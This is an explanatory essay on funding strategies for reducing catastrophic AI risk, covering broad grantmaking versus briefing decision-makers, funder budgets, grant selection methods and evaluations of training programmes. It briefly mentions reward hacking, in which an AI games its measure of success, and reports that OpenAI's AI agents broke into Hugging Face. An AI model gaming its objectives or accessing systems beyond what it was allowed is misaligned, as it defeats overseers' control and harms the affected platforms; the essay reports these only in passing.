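# Reducing Catastrophic AI Risk: Broad Grantmaking or Targeted Influence on Decision-Makers

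## The two strategies and the case for each

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control, causes mass death or lasting harm to civilisation. Misuse could mean terrorists using an AI system to engineer a deadlier pathogen, or a regime using AI surveillance and propaganda to entrench itself. Loss of control could mean people handing critical decisions to AI agents faster than is safe. Berger and Oehlsen give these examples in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which describes how the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds work on the problem.

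People who want to lower the risk can follow two strategies. The first, broad grantmaking, means giving money to many people and organisations so that a whole field of work grows. In autumn 2026, for instance, the Astralis Foundation's call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited researchers, writers and others to propose projects on how "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China, could make AI development safer. The foundation offered about $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. That is enough for five to a hundred projects, and the foundation did not need to know beforehand which would matter.

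Targeted influence means trying to change particular decisions by reaching the few people who make them. A much-cited example comes from nuclear weapons. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report for it on who would control the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later spoke of its "astounding effect" and recalled that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within about a month. Carter helped the senators' aides draft the bill that created a programme to act on the problem. By 2013 the programme had eliminated about 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles, according to Open Philanthropy's 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

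It is harder to tell how much of this the briefing caused. According to Carter's own account, which the post quotes in a note, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he came to see them. The briefing's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, could be anything from an entire law to a better draft of one that was coming anyway.

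### Who decides

A decision-maker is a person whose own choice can change how AI is built or governed. Company heads are the obvious case because they choose when to release a model and whether to let outsiders inspect it. In late September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and other firms met President Trump at the White House and agreed to voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, according to *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (hcs_$reboot, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Boards can replace a company's head. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he was back within a week.

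Ministers and their advisers decide what a government asks of the companies. Shortly after that meeting, Trump put four officials in charge of a White House AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". They include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards, which is a large decision to leave to one official. However, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the task force has no statutory authority, so its members are better able to pressure companies than to compel them.

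Legislators, regulators and judges have the power to compel AI companies to act. Members of Congress can decide whether American states may regulate AI; a proposed moratorium on state rules failed after a campaign against it. Regulators choose which companies to investigate under existing laws, as the Federal Trade Commission can when it suspects a firm of deceiving its customers. Judges decide how existing law applies to new products. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. The courts will have to settle how far consumer-protection law reaches. Nobody may brief a judge in private about a pending case, so people who want to influence judges have to use court filings and published argument.

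### How much money there is

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives the same figure, taken from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. That post is dated 20 February 2017, so its total for the year was a projection and is only rough. Funding has since grown so much that the error hardly matters. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026.

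Coefficient's own published figures are slightly lower because they cover only technical safety, security and field-building (training, recruiting and connecting people to work on a problem). *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) puts these commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 the foundation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient also directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that total covers all its causes and is separate from the 2026 plan (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

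Other funders are growing too. The estimates below come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026 largely from public information and guesswork.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
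| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the smaller funders added, the digest's figures come to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though these totals count some money twice where one funder gives through another. Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. A small staff at one foundation therefore makes most of the choices in broad grantmaking, even though the money goes to many recipients. 80,000 Hours reports that a shortage of such staff already holds spending back. More money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

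### The case for funding many

Nobody knows which idea will work. In the 2020 post where he told the Nunn–Lugar story, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was unsure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or raise it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for this doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, which comes on top of the usual doubt about whether anyone can reach it.

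Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of producing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value halves to 20 units and each unit costs $50,000, even though success is twice as likely as harm. He found this problem more common in governance work than in technical research, which is one reason the foundation funded research on which goals were worth pursuing.

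A funder who cannot rank the ideas can still fund many of them. Suppose fifty projects each have a one-in-fifty chance of mattering a great deal, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. A funder who backs a single project has a 2% chance, unless the extra money makes that project far more likely to work. The foundation uses the term "hits-based giving" for its willingness to accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

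Spreading the money also lets a funder back people who disagree with each other. Berger and Oehlsen mention two groups funded by their foundation whose papers pointed toward opposite conclusions. One group found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, at the think tank RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. A funder can pay for both and wait to see who is right, while an adviser who has twenty minutes with a minister usually has to pick one.

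The weak point of the arithmetic is its assumption that projects succeed or fail independently. If AI becomes dangerous in three years, fifty projects that each need ten years will all fail.

### The case for reaching a few

Research lowers the risk only when somebody acts on it. An excellent safety test protects nobody if no company runs it and no government requires it, and few people have the power to make either happen. At a single White House meeting in September, for example, executives from a handful of firms agreed to audits that would cover much of the world's most advanced AI. *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, by the linked campaign groups AIGSI and AISGF, argues for explaining the problem to decision-makers, some of whom will then become allies and argue for treaties and laws. The groups also call their work the most effective use of money there is, but they are raising funds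 on that claim, so it deserves the same skepticism as any fundraiser's claim.

Targeted influence also has an advantage in timing, because advice is worth little once a decision has been made. The Super Intelligence Force began work in mid-October 2026 with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and put Emil Michael, one of its leaders, in charge of setting up incident reporting. Someone its members already trust can give them useful advice within those four months, but a doctoral student who starts on a grant this year cannot.

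Shorter timelines do not favour influence as clearly as this suggests. The head of AI and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving also believes that transformative AI, meaning AI at least as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, may arrive within a few years. Her foundation has responded by making larger grants faster. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The grant will take longer to have an effect, because the institute still has to recruit the mathematicians and they have to produce results.

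Access also carries sign uncertainty, since it can be unclear whether its effect was good or bad. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to worry about human extinction from AI, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to his organisation's lead donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. DeepMind was the first company with the declared aim of building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task. Yudkowsky's introduction therefore helped start the race to build a technology he feared, though it may also have put people who took the danger seriously at the front of that race. There is no way to know whether things would have gone better without it.

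Campos and Schiff argue that some of the harms the field exists to prevent may appear only in the future, so funders and advisers get little feedback on whether their strategy works. This problem affects both strategies about equally. Grantmakers can count papers and trained researchers, and advisers can count meetings and amended bills, but neither count measures catastrophes avoided.

### An older sense of "broad" and "targeted"

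Writers on the long-run future use "broad" and "targeted" differently. The philosopher Nick Beckstead drew the distinction in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), and returned to it that July in a talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. He calls an attempt targeted if it deals with a specific pivotal challenge that humanity will face, and broad if it improves humanity's general capacity to deal with whatever comes, for example through better education or a more peaceful world. By these definitions, a grant for AI safety research and a briefing for a senator are both targeted, because both aim at one risk.

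The arguments over Beckstead's question still bear on the choice between grants and influence. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his thought experiment about a reader in 1500 who learns from a novel that telephones might one day exist. That reader would have wasted their life drafting telephone designs, but could have helped later generations invent the telephone by teaching or by defending science against its enemies. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries mislead, because most of today's risk of human extinction comes from technologies that people have developed since the mid-twentieth century. He argues that because the danger is now in view, specific work on it can accomplish more than it could have in 1500. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money than specific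 work.

Beckstead's reader lived centuries before the telephone, so the analogy loses most of its force for somebody who expects transformative AI within five years. It still gives somebody who expects it in forty years a decent reason to fund general skill and knowledge and to be wary of relying entirely on this year's policy proposal.

### One budget for both

Grants pay for much of the advising. Foundations paid for the report that Carter took to the senators, and 80,000 Hours notes that the campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws also relied on philanthropic money. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient funds. Redwood was acting as an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests or reviews an AI company's models or safety claims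 without being part of the company. A grant for technical research had therefore also given Redwood a chance to be heard by one of the most powerful companies in the field.

So the choice is usually about how to divide resources between the two strategies. It depends on marginal value, the good that the next dollar or working hour does, which can differ a great deal from the average. Grants may have done more good than briefings so far, yet the next million dollars might do more good if spent on briefings. The reverse is also possible. Working time is harder to divide than money. A former congressional aide who understands AI can spend next year judging proposals at a foundation or advising a senator, but will struggle to do both well.

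American donors also have to choose between the two legal forms that most non-profits in this area take. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) organisation are tax-deductible, but the organisation may do only a limited amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but donors can't deduct their gifts. Lobbying here means pressing for or against legislation, so training researchers, publishing analysis or briefing the head of an AI company doesn't count towards a 501(c)(3)'s limit. A sustained campaign for a particular bill usually needs a 501(c)(4).

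## How a grant programme finds and chooses projects

Around the end of 2024, the researcher Jason Gross asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 for computing time for one experiment. Jake Mendel, the grantmaker who handled the request, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that he talked with Gross several times and encouraged him to make more ambitious plans. Gross and a collaborator, Rajashree Agrawal, eventually received $1 million and went on to start Theorem, a company that works on formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. Few grants grow this much, but most go through the same steps.

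### From first contact to renewal

Gross approached the funder himself, but grantmakers also spend much of their time looking for people who have not applied. According to 80,000 Hours, they hunt for leads at conferences and read new research to find people with interesting ideas, then ask those people what they would do with a million dollars.

Once there is a proposal, the grantmaker investigates whether the project would matter if it went well and whether the applicants can make it go well. Mendel was fairly hopeful that formal verification could reduce the danger from AI, partly because it might limit "reward hacking", in which an AI system games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Judging people takes a different skill. 80,000 Hours gives an example, blended from real cases, of an applicant whose last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates, but who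 has since had anger-management training and seems to get on with their new team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to mark the proposal down for that and, if they fund it anyway, how to monitor the team.

Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their achievements, so the grantmaker also talks to people who have worked closely with them and to neutral experts who can assess their work. When the experts disagree, the grantmaker has to know enough to decide whom to trust.

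Grantmakers can usually make only a rough estimate of a grant's effect. Suppose a $500,000 campaign would raise a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 14%. Each percentage point then costs $125,000, which a funder can compare with the cost per point of other campaigns. But nobody can say with similar confidence how much the law would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Grantmakers in AI safety therefore use arithmetic mainly for parts of a problem, such as a bill's prospects or the likely attendance at a conference. For the rest, they rely on rules of thumb, the results of similar grants, colleagues' opinions and gut feeling.

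The grantmaker then writes up the case for whoever approves the money. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. At some other funders, the donor decides personally. Donors tend to know the field less well than the staff do and to care more about whether a project excites them, so the grantmaker has to persuade the donor as well as analyse the project.

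The terms of an approved grant vary. The funder may let the recipient decide how to spend the money, pay for only part of the work, or promise more if the project reaches certain milestones. It may also fund the team for a different project, which is roughly what happened to Gross. Afterwards the funder and recipient stay in touch, anywhere from once a year to every other week.

Renewal can be quick if the work is going well, and grantmakers sometimes use it to push for growth. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is worth $68 million over three years, more than double what the foundation gave it over the previous four. Refusing to renew is harder. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they had warned a recipient that things were going badly, but the recipient was still shocked when the money stopped.

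Theorem has since raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up programme's cohort. This is good evidence that Mendel picked capable founders, but it provides very little evidence about whether their company will make AI safer.

### Waiting for proposals or making them

In an open call, applicants decide what the project is. The funder hears ideas it would never have had, but has a great deal to read. A request for proposals narrows the field by describing the work the funder wants, though a single request can still bring in 500 projects. When Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited technical AI safety research in 2025, Mendel contributed to the parts on theory and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A colleague who commented on his post thought the applications in those areas were better than if someone less knowledgeable had written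 the text.

Active grantmaking means seeking out or designing projects to fund, instead of waiting for applications. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2026) in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how his foundation, Coefficient, does it. Staff identify something the field lacks, headhunt a founder and help them set up quickly. His examples of gaps include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. This work takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications, and Coefficient closed one of its requests for proposals to make time for it.

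The two approaches overlap. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that it run a fellowship in practical policy skills as well as doing research. The institute had already considered the idea, and it went ahead because of his advice and a grant. An outsider who saw only the final application could not have known whose idea it was.

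In regranting, a funder gives a sum to each of several trusted people, who then make grants on their own judgement. At Manifund, one of the platforms in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, everything is public and money can go out within days. Regranting suits researchers who would make good judges but don't want to give up research. One critic of Coefficient's technical grants sent the foundation a list of about ten people he thought it should recruit, and reported that many of them would rather regrant than take a job there. Because nobody else has to agree, one regrantor's blind spot or loyalty to a friend can decide a grant. Publishing every decision helps, but only after the money has been paid out.

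A funder can also delegate grantmaking to whole organisations. In global health, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) for "Launchpad Funds" offers money to people who will start or expand their own grantmaking funds. One criterion is whether a fund could later spend $100 million or more of other donors' money well.

### Combining several judges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, has several "recommenders" judge the same applications. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do at each organisation. An algorithm then gives the recommenders turns, and on each turn it allocates money to the organisation where that recommender values it most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

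In an invented example, Rosa and Tom each have $200,000 to give to organisations A, B and C in steps of $100,000. The table shows the value each of them puts on every step.

| | A, first step | A, second step | B, first step | B, second step | C, first step | C, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Rosa starts and gives $100,000 to A. Tom also likes A best, but he values a second $100,000 for A at only 2, so he gives to C. Rosa then gives to B, and Tom gives C another $100,000. C ends up with $200,000 although Rosa thinks it worthless, and Tom has given nothing to his favourite. If the two had averaged their values before spending the same $400,000, A would have received $200,000 and B and C $100,000 each. Compared with averaging, which favours projects that no judge objects to, taking turns protects a project that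 one judge values highly.

Twelve recommenders took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, and the organisers added a simulated one whose values were the average of everyone else's. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* attributes $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total to the simulated recommender. Tallinn also stated how much he valued deferring to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. His influence was large. The organisers had expected the three recommenders in the "Freedom Track", which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of power, to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $13.99 million.

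A large gap between what two tracks gave a project doesn't necessarily mean that they disagreed about its merits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the six recommenders in the main track. The main-track figure may be low only because somebody else paid first, as with Tom's zero for A. Two of the main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead the institute and may have had to stay out of the decision.

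A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, which is slow for an organisation waiting to hire. To shorten the wait, the fund offers "Speculation Grants", smaller sums that trusted individuals can approve early and that usually arrive within a month of approval. These grants also act as a filter, since over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had already received one. Past recipients who want more funding have to apply again, usually to different recommenders. This helps protect against favouring past recipients, but it also means that an organisation can't count on being funded again, even if it did well in the previous round.

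### Recruiting founders

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people who will start ambitious AI safety organisations. It is a form of active grantmaking in which the search for founders is open to the public. *About Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder, direct outreach and pitch days. The foundation is particularly interested in staff at the leading AI companies and thinks many of them could do more good by starting something of their own.

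The sums are large by the standards of the field. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three levels of funding: $200,000 to $2 million for nine to eighteen months of developing an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow an organisation, and $20 million to over $200 million for a world-class founding team or an organisation with a strong record. Promising candidates send a proposal and then give a short pitch, and the foundation aims to decide quickly after that. A founder whose idea takes off after three months can apply for the next level immediately.

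To cope with the volume, Coefficient automatically discards submissions that have no direct connection to catastrophic AI risk or that its software flags as AI-written, and it does not expect to answer everyone. These are sensible ways to save time, but Coefficient will probably miss some good founders who write badly or use a chatbot to polish their prose.

A funder issuing a request for proposals asks mostly for a plan, whereas Tailwind bets mostly on a person. Betting on a person makes sense when the plan is likely to change within months. But Tailwind is too new to have a track record, and mistakes at this scale are expensive. Larger grants also make grantmaking less broad. The foundation recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The same money would pay for 160 projects at $1 million each.

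### Why staff time limits spending

Muehlhauser estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Granting an extra $1 billion a year would therefore take about 33 new grantmakers at $30 million each, or 10 at $100 million each. Mendel's technical team had three grant investigators at the end of 2025 and expected to give over $140 million that year, or about $47 million each. At that rate, the extra $1 billion would take 21 or 22 new grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, assumed that about 50 people in the world do this work full-time. If so, the profession would have to grow by between a fifth and two-thirds.

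Making larger grants reduces the number of projects an investigator has to approve. Moving $30 million takes thirty grants of $1 million but only three of $10 million. Coefficient has taken this approach, and it made most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026.

Muehlhauser says that when the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Mendel says that his team tripled within a year and roughly tripled its grants, with about the same mix of good and mediocre ones. Both were advertising jobs when they wrote this, and the foundation was also becoming more willing to spend, so hiring may not explain all of the growth in grants.

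The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the claim puzzling. He could name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that the fund's temporary recommenders investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. In his view, if that works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

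Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient. It may have good uses for more money, but not good enough to beat Coefficient's other options. It may have found new uses for money shortly after its last grant, or it may be waiting for a review. Only the last two reasons reflect a shortage of staff time. He added that his new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which temporary recommenders don't do.

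Abramovitch objected that there were, by his estimate, about 1,400 people working on AI safety, or 28 for each grantmaker, and that many of them work for companies or governments and need no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the number of people who could join the field if funded is more relevant. Abramovitch was unconvinced. He argued that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

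He has some support from inside the foundation. Favaloro, who made technical grants there when it was still Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held spending back, but he had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. The two shortages are hard to separate, because active grantmakers create some of the projects they fund. Hiring thirty people might do a lot about a shortage of founders if they can find founders, but would do little if they only read applications.

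### Adverse selection and the counterfactual test

A new grantmaker who finds a promising unfunded project should ask why nobody has funded it. Perhaps nobody noticed it, or several funders looked closely and turned it down for good reasons. Such rejections lead to adverse selection, where the proposals still looking for money are worse, on average, than those already funded.

Suppose one proposal in five is good, and a competent funder rejects 30% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, the funder rejects 6 good ones and 72 bad ones, so a rejected proposal has about an 8% chance of being good. A second rejection by an equally competent funder who judges independently lowers this to under 3%. But if the first funder never got round to reading the proposal, the chance is still 20%.

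It therefore matters a lot whether a funder rejected a project or ran out of time to consider it, and outsiders often cannot tell. Muehlhauser said he knew unfavourable things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients and wondered whether its recommenders would have chosen differently with more time and context. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which applications it had rejected and which it had not reached. Some of what grantmakers know is confidential, but even an answer without reasons would help.

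A grant programme also has to consider whether someone else would fund the project anyway. If so, the grant mostly frees the other funder's money, and its effect depends on what that funder does with it. Speed matters too, because a founder who waits six months for approval may have taken a job by then. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and used the foundation's money to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower process would probably have lost them.

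Those offers also make the grant's effect harder to estimate. The effect is the value of the new organisation minus the value of what the two would otherwise have done. It could be small if they had turned down good safety jobs, or large if they had been about to build more powerful models. Mendel's evidence for the Theorem grant has a similar weakness. Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without him, but people who have just received $1 million tend to give their funder too much credit.

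### Written scores and the people who judge

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025 after the main AI safety funders declined to support it. He has an obvious grievance, but he also spent five years helping to run government grant competitions for homelessness services, experience that few of his critics share. Applicants in those competitions knew beforehand how they would be scored. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't count, and everyone could see the final ranking.

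He found nothing comparable at the major AI safety funders. Open Philanthropy had published criteria for governance grants, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but weighed them "holistically". It rejected his group for falling short of an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) organisations, but did not specify the bar in its rejection letter. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, scored applications from −5 to +5, but its reviewers had no common list of what earned a point. *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, a more recent critique based partly on conversations with grantmakers at major funders, argues that these grantmakers seem to have no explicit written strategy for judging proposals.

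Green-Lowe also looked at the backgrounds of the people who judge projects. Using public biographies of staff at five funders, he counted about four academic-style thinkers for each political advocate. He argued that people with research backgrounds find research easier to appreciate, and that without written criteria nothing forces them to notice this preference. He concluded that funders should move money from research to advocacy, but that larger claim needs its own evidence. The staff ratio points to a possible source of bias without showing that any particular decision was wrong.

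One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that fixed targets invite gaming, because if a funder rewards meetings with congressional staff, groups will arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe answered that the funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and can overrule the total score as long as it explains why. Another grantmaker doubted that any well-functioning fund uses formal criteria, but Green-Lowe had seen it done during his years in homelessness funding.

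Mendel was not answering Green-Lowe, but his account of the job contains a better reply: "Grantmakers don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them." A scoring sheet can rank 500 applications, but it would have been less help with Gross, whose application for $10,000 gave no hint of the company that came out of it. Housing programmes also resemble one another and produce results that an inspector can count. A funder comparing a mathematics institute with a lobbying group has to decide how many points each kind of work deserves, which is what Green-Lowe and the funders disagree about.

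Still, writing the points down would make the disagreement visible, and it would take little extra work for open calls and renewals, where grantmakers have a finished proposal to score. Green-Lowe would also accept individual grantmakers publishing their own priorities. At least one has done so, in the essay *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, which limits its author's grants to work that might delay or prevent a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

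Others share the advocates' complaint that grantmakers don't understand the work they judge. The critic who proposed a list of regrantors said that most of Coefficient's grantmakers lack a technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Mendel's colleague, arguing that the foundation should hire more people, said that without Mendel it would have made fewer and less effective grants in theory and interpretability, because the colleague did not know those areas nearly as well. That is a good argument for hiring, but it is also close to Green-Lowe's point, since it means that what a foundation funds depends on what its staff happen to know. In 2026 Coefficient hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

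## What grants have produced: researchers, institutions and tests

Grants train people or pay people who are already trained. The findings and tools these people produce can lower catastrophic AI risk only if a company or government uses them to make AI safer. Funders have counted people and papers for about ten years. They know much less about how many of those people and papers the field would have had without the grants, and almost nothing about whether companies and governments have used the results to make AI safer.

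### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. DeepMind's founders and AI research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that the institute picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. Three teams studied how an AI system could learn what people want by watching how they behave. Others worked on systems that explain their decisions, on human control of weapons and on AI's effects on the economy.

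Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 and reviewed the results after a year and a half. By then grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or joined 87 workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The foundation took little credit for these totals because the competition would have gone ahead without it. It estimated that its money had added about eight of the 37 projects, which had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute. That comes to roughly $148,000 per extra project. The true cost may be higher, since the institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other budgets. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well.

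In a review that was unusually frank for a funder, staff thought that eight of the 37 grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work without the money. They had also become more worried about researchers who relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. Many of the projects received about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student, and so little money is unlikely to have changed the direction of many careers.

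One possible benefit came more from the letter than from the grants. Partly because of the letter, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, who persuaded the agency to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence on government research funding than it had expected.

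### Courses, fellowships and the size of the field

Much of the funding for researchers now goes to training programmes. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks and gives each researcher a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up.

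Such figures depend on when alumni are asked and which of them reply. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of one group were working full-time on AI safety within five months. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, put the share doing alignment work at 78%, including 29% who were doing research independently. Only 72 alumni (46%) replied to that survey, so the share among all alumni could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were doing alignment work, to about 90%, if all of them were. MATS said at the time that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, which would remove most of this doubt.

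It would not show how many of them needed MATS. In the same survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen might have entered the field anyway.

BlueDot Impact runs online courses on a much larger scale. It had trained over 4,500 people by October 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* later put the number reached at more than 7,000, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. BlueDot has a staff of seven. 80,000 Hours estimates that even if the courses made each of those 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is a guess, however. At 1%, BlueDot would deserve credit for about ten careers, and if the courses doubled people's chances of joining, about 500.

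The field has grown from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, by 80,000 Hours' count. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, estimates 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. The two counts probably differ in whom they include, but either figure implies large growth. It is harder to tell how much of that growth the funders caused, because ChatGPT's release midway through the period would have drawn people in anyway.

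Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. This is decent evidence that the projects matter, but the survey left out people who took the same courses and then chose other careers. The foundation's staff put real weight on such surveys. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one of its grantmakers uses them to argue that many new hires at safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining field-building groups.

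### The missing comparison group

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), a professional evaluator with no stake in the programmes, audited 17 training programmes, including MATS and BlueDot. None of the programmes had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part, although funders had spent at least $70 million on such programmes. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot advertised that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining an impactful role or explaining how it got the figure.

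She points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. The second condition is harder to check. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that around 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. If hundreds of capable people apply for each research job, training one more mainly changes who gets it. 80,000 Hours disagrees, saying that only a small fraction of applicants have what employers want and that the best candidate is often far better than the second best. Employers' hiring records could show which view is right, but nobody seems to have collected them.

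The first condition is easier to test. Most programmes score their applicants, so an evaluator could compare where those just above and just below the cutoff work 18 months later. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, because scores are noisy. When a senior researcher re-rated 60 junior researchers after seeing years more evidence, the average rating barely changed, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale.

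Such a study needs more people than one programme usually has. Suppose 70% of those accepted and 50% of those narrowly rejected end up in AI safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the evaluator needs about 90 people in each group. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the evaluator needs nearly 400 in each. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data.

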